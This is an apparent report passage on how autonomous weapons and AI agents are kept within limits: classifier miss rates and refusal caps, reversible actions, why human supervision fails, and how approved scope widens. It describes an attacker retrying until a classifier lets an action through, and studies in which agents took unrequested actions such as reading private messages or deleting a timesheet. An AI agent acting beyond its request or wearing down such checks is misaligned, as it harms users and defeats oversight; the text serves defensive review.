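A cap on refused requests also helps against an attacker who keeps trying. The classifier in the earlier example, which misses 2% of unwanted actions, gives an attacker an 87% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts. If the service suspends the agent after five refusals, the chance falls to about 10%. But if the same classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate actions, a legitimate task of 1,000 actions would trigger the suspension more than half the time. The company would need to set the cap according to the length of the task.

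### Places where mistakes do less harm

Keeping civilians out of the area removes civilian lookalikes and makes the remaining mistakes less harmful. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare and enforce exclusion zones. On land they can use barriers, signs and spoken warnings, though these measures did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines. Exclusion is also hardest to enforce in towns, where a mistake is most likely to kill someone. A reviewer should ask who will enforce the exclusion and what the weapon will do if the exclusion fails.

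A company can reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes by making them reversible. It can give the agent a copy of the files to work on, keep deleted files for 30 days, or hold each payment for a day before sending it. The agent makes just as many mistakes, but someone has time to undo them. These measures do not work for a leaked document. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

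### How much of the good record comes from the class

The land-based Phalanx has a better public record than one might expect given where it is used. At the 2016 meeting, Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said it had shot down missiles and mortars in hundreds of attacks since 2005. A speaker added that there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years.

This is encouraging but limited evidence about the target class. If "hundreds" means 300 independent engagements, a perfect record is still consistent with a true rate of about one harmful incident per 100 engagements. The weapon also had other safeguards. Its computer used civilian flight paths to set the zones where it could fire, its rounds destroyed themselves in the air, it operated for limited periods, and a commander could switch it off.

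A reviewer also cannot isolate the effect of the setting by comparing this weapon with the naval gun. The land version has a narrower target class, different ammunition and different operating rules, any of which could explain a difference in the accident rate.

A calculation with one unchanged profile shows how much the setting can matter. Suppose the profile wrongly matches one friendly or civilian aircraft in 10,000, and the gun spends 1,000 hours in automatic mode:

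| | Ship far out at sea | Base near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within range | One every 10 hours | 40 an hour |
| Aircraft in 1,000 hours | 100 | 40,000 |
| Expected false engagements without other safeguards | 0.01 | 4 |

The no-fire zones and operators would have to prevent 399 of every 400 false engagements to make the gun near the airport as safe as the one at sea. These figures are invented, but a navy or army could measure the real ones by recording the radar tracks of aircraft in both places and replaying them through the same software with the gun disconnected.

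If the profile matched no friendly aircraft in either place, the narrow target class would explain most of the good record. Suppose instead that it matched 40 near the airport, the no-fire zones excluded 37, and operators stopped the other three. The good record there would depend on the zones and operators, and would be a poor reason to remove either. Testers should also switch off each safeguard in turn, because the operators might have caught many of the 37 without the zones.

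Near misses in service are useful for the same reason, and a count of accidents would leave them out. A speaker at the 2016 meeting said that Iron Dome, an Israeli rocket-defence system, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

### Why supervision may fail

Boulanin and colleagues describe three common problems when people supervise autonomous systems:

- **Over-trust:** operators check a system less carefully as they come to think of it as reliable, especially when they have other work to do.
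- **Under-trust:** operators ignore or override correct information, often because the system has given false alarms before. The report's example is USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.
- **Loss of awareness:** operators who have only been watching cannot understand an emergency fast enough to act.

The report puts the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 in the last group. The British inquiry found that crews had learned to trust the system, which suggests that over-trust also contributed. Afterwards, the officer in charge of the Patriots asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

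More staff can help, but the numbers rise quickly. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work the report cites, proposed a formula for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Ten drones with one camera each would need 21 people. An armed force that wants autonomous weapons to save staff is unlikely to provide that many. The report also recommends giving operators an active task, since people pay more attention when searching for something than when only monitoring a machine.

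Supervision can also fail if an opponent jams the communication link. The weapon then needs a fail-safe, such as returning to base or destroying itself, and its other limits have to be strict enough to contain it without an operator.

According to a UN transcript, one delegation to the UN expert group argued that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice. This is largely right for a gun that has only a few seconds to fire effectively, but an operator can keep the ability to switch off a slower weapon without controlling its every move.

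#### Two studies of people supervising AI agents

The evidence about software is more direct. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

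One group had to approve every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. In the last group, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Group | Unrequested actions shown to users | Approved by users | Share of all unrequested actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
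| Approve every action | 238 | 96 (40%) | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 308 | 142 (46%) | 46% |
| Users' own rules | 199 | 133 (67%) | 60% |

The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on human approval. The model detected every unrequested action and referred it to the user, yet nearly half still went ahead.

Writing rules in advance did not help much because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They saw fewer prompts than the group that had to approve every action, about 11 instead of 18, but let more unrequested actions through, so too many prompts cannot fully explain why people miss these actions. Participants in all the groups also reported feeling highly in control, so a user's confidence is poor evidence that supervision works.

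The exact percentages may not apply to real work, because the average session took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. But 35% of that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with its own rules, which makes the comparison between groups less certain.

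*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Because the study collected only failures, it does not show how often supervision succeeds.

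Better prompts can fix only part of this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A payee's account number, for example, means little without a verified supplier record. A company should therefore have software refuse actions the task never requires, and save human approval for a few serious actions that the approver has the time and information to check.

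### How a narrow class widens after approval

Users and developers keep changing a system after a reviewer approves it, and even a small change can greatly raise the risk of a false engagement. Suppose a munition's library covers ten types of radar and gives an α of 0.001. Someone then adds an eleventh type that resembles a common ship's radar, which raises α to 0.01. The chance of a false engagement over 50 km² rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

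Retraining a model can also change the match set, even if "tanks" is still the only approved target. One speaker at the 2016 meeting described research on software that would learn new targets during a mission and add them to its library. The match set could then change after the last person had checked it.

Agents tend to gain permissions because each one saves the user some trouble. Some coding tools let users approve an action once, for a whole session, or for longer. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful with familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A permission granted to meet a deadline may remain in place long after the job is finished.

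An agent's scope can also grow when an outside service adds a new tool. Yan tested a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences so that a user's existing rules can cover new ones. The classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked under a simulated rule of "never" for each kind of action.

Moving a system to a new theatre can increase the risk even if the system itself does not change. This happened with the Patriot, which was intended for a war against missiles but was used in skies crowded with aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War.

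The ICRC warned in its position paper on the laws of war that states are loosening the constraints on where and against what they use autonomous weapons. It cites interest in more types of targets and situations, offensive loitering munitions, swarms, and AI in targeting, and fears that these practices may become hard to reverse. The paper does not measure this trend, but the Phalanx is an example. Its target class began with missiles, and upgrades have added boats, helicopters and drones.

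A good safety record can speed up this process. If a weapon has caused no accidents in empty seas under close supervision, its users may cite that record when they ask to use it near a city with fewer operators, even if the record was due to the empty seas and close supervision.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

The ICRC calls for a new legal review when a weapon's functioning changes. For a system with a narrow target class, a change to its limits on area, time, number of actions or supervision should also trigger a review, because the original approval relied on those limits.

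| Change | Records that would reveal it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New library entry or wider signal range | Dated library versions, with the name of whoever approved each change | Lookalikes for the new entry |
| Updated model or matching threshold | Software versions and test results | False acceptances, using unfamiliar objects |
| Larger area, longer activation or higher cap | Settings for each mission | Expected false engagements and the worst possible loss |
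| New theatre | Deployment orders and counts of local traffic | Density of lookalikes and civilians |
| Fewer supervisors or more systems for each one | Duty rosters and response times | Whether supervisors can still stop an error in time |
| New tool or standing permission for an agent | Permission logs with expiry dates | What the agent can now do in total |

Some warning signs appear only in the system's activity. Operators should log every wrong match, including those they stopped, because a rise in near misses may come before the first accident. A company can test its supervisors by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse. If they approve 40% of these, as the first group in Yan's study did with unrequested actions, the reviewer should not count human approval as a strong safeguard.

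Fully reviewing every small change would be slow, and reviewers might start approving changes as carelessly as users approve prompts. A change that provably removes objects from the match set and adds none can usually get a lighter check. The forged invoice is an exception, because the fraudster chose the one payment that remained. A learned model needs the full test after every update, since nobody can prove that its new match set lies inside the old one.

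Reviewers should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one they originally approved. Ten updates that each raise α by 20% may all look minor, but together they multiply it by more than six.
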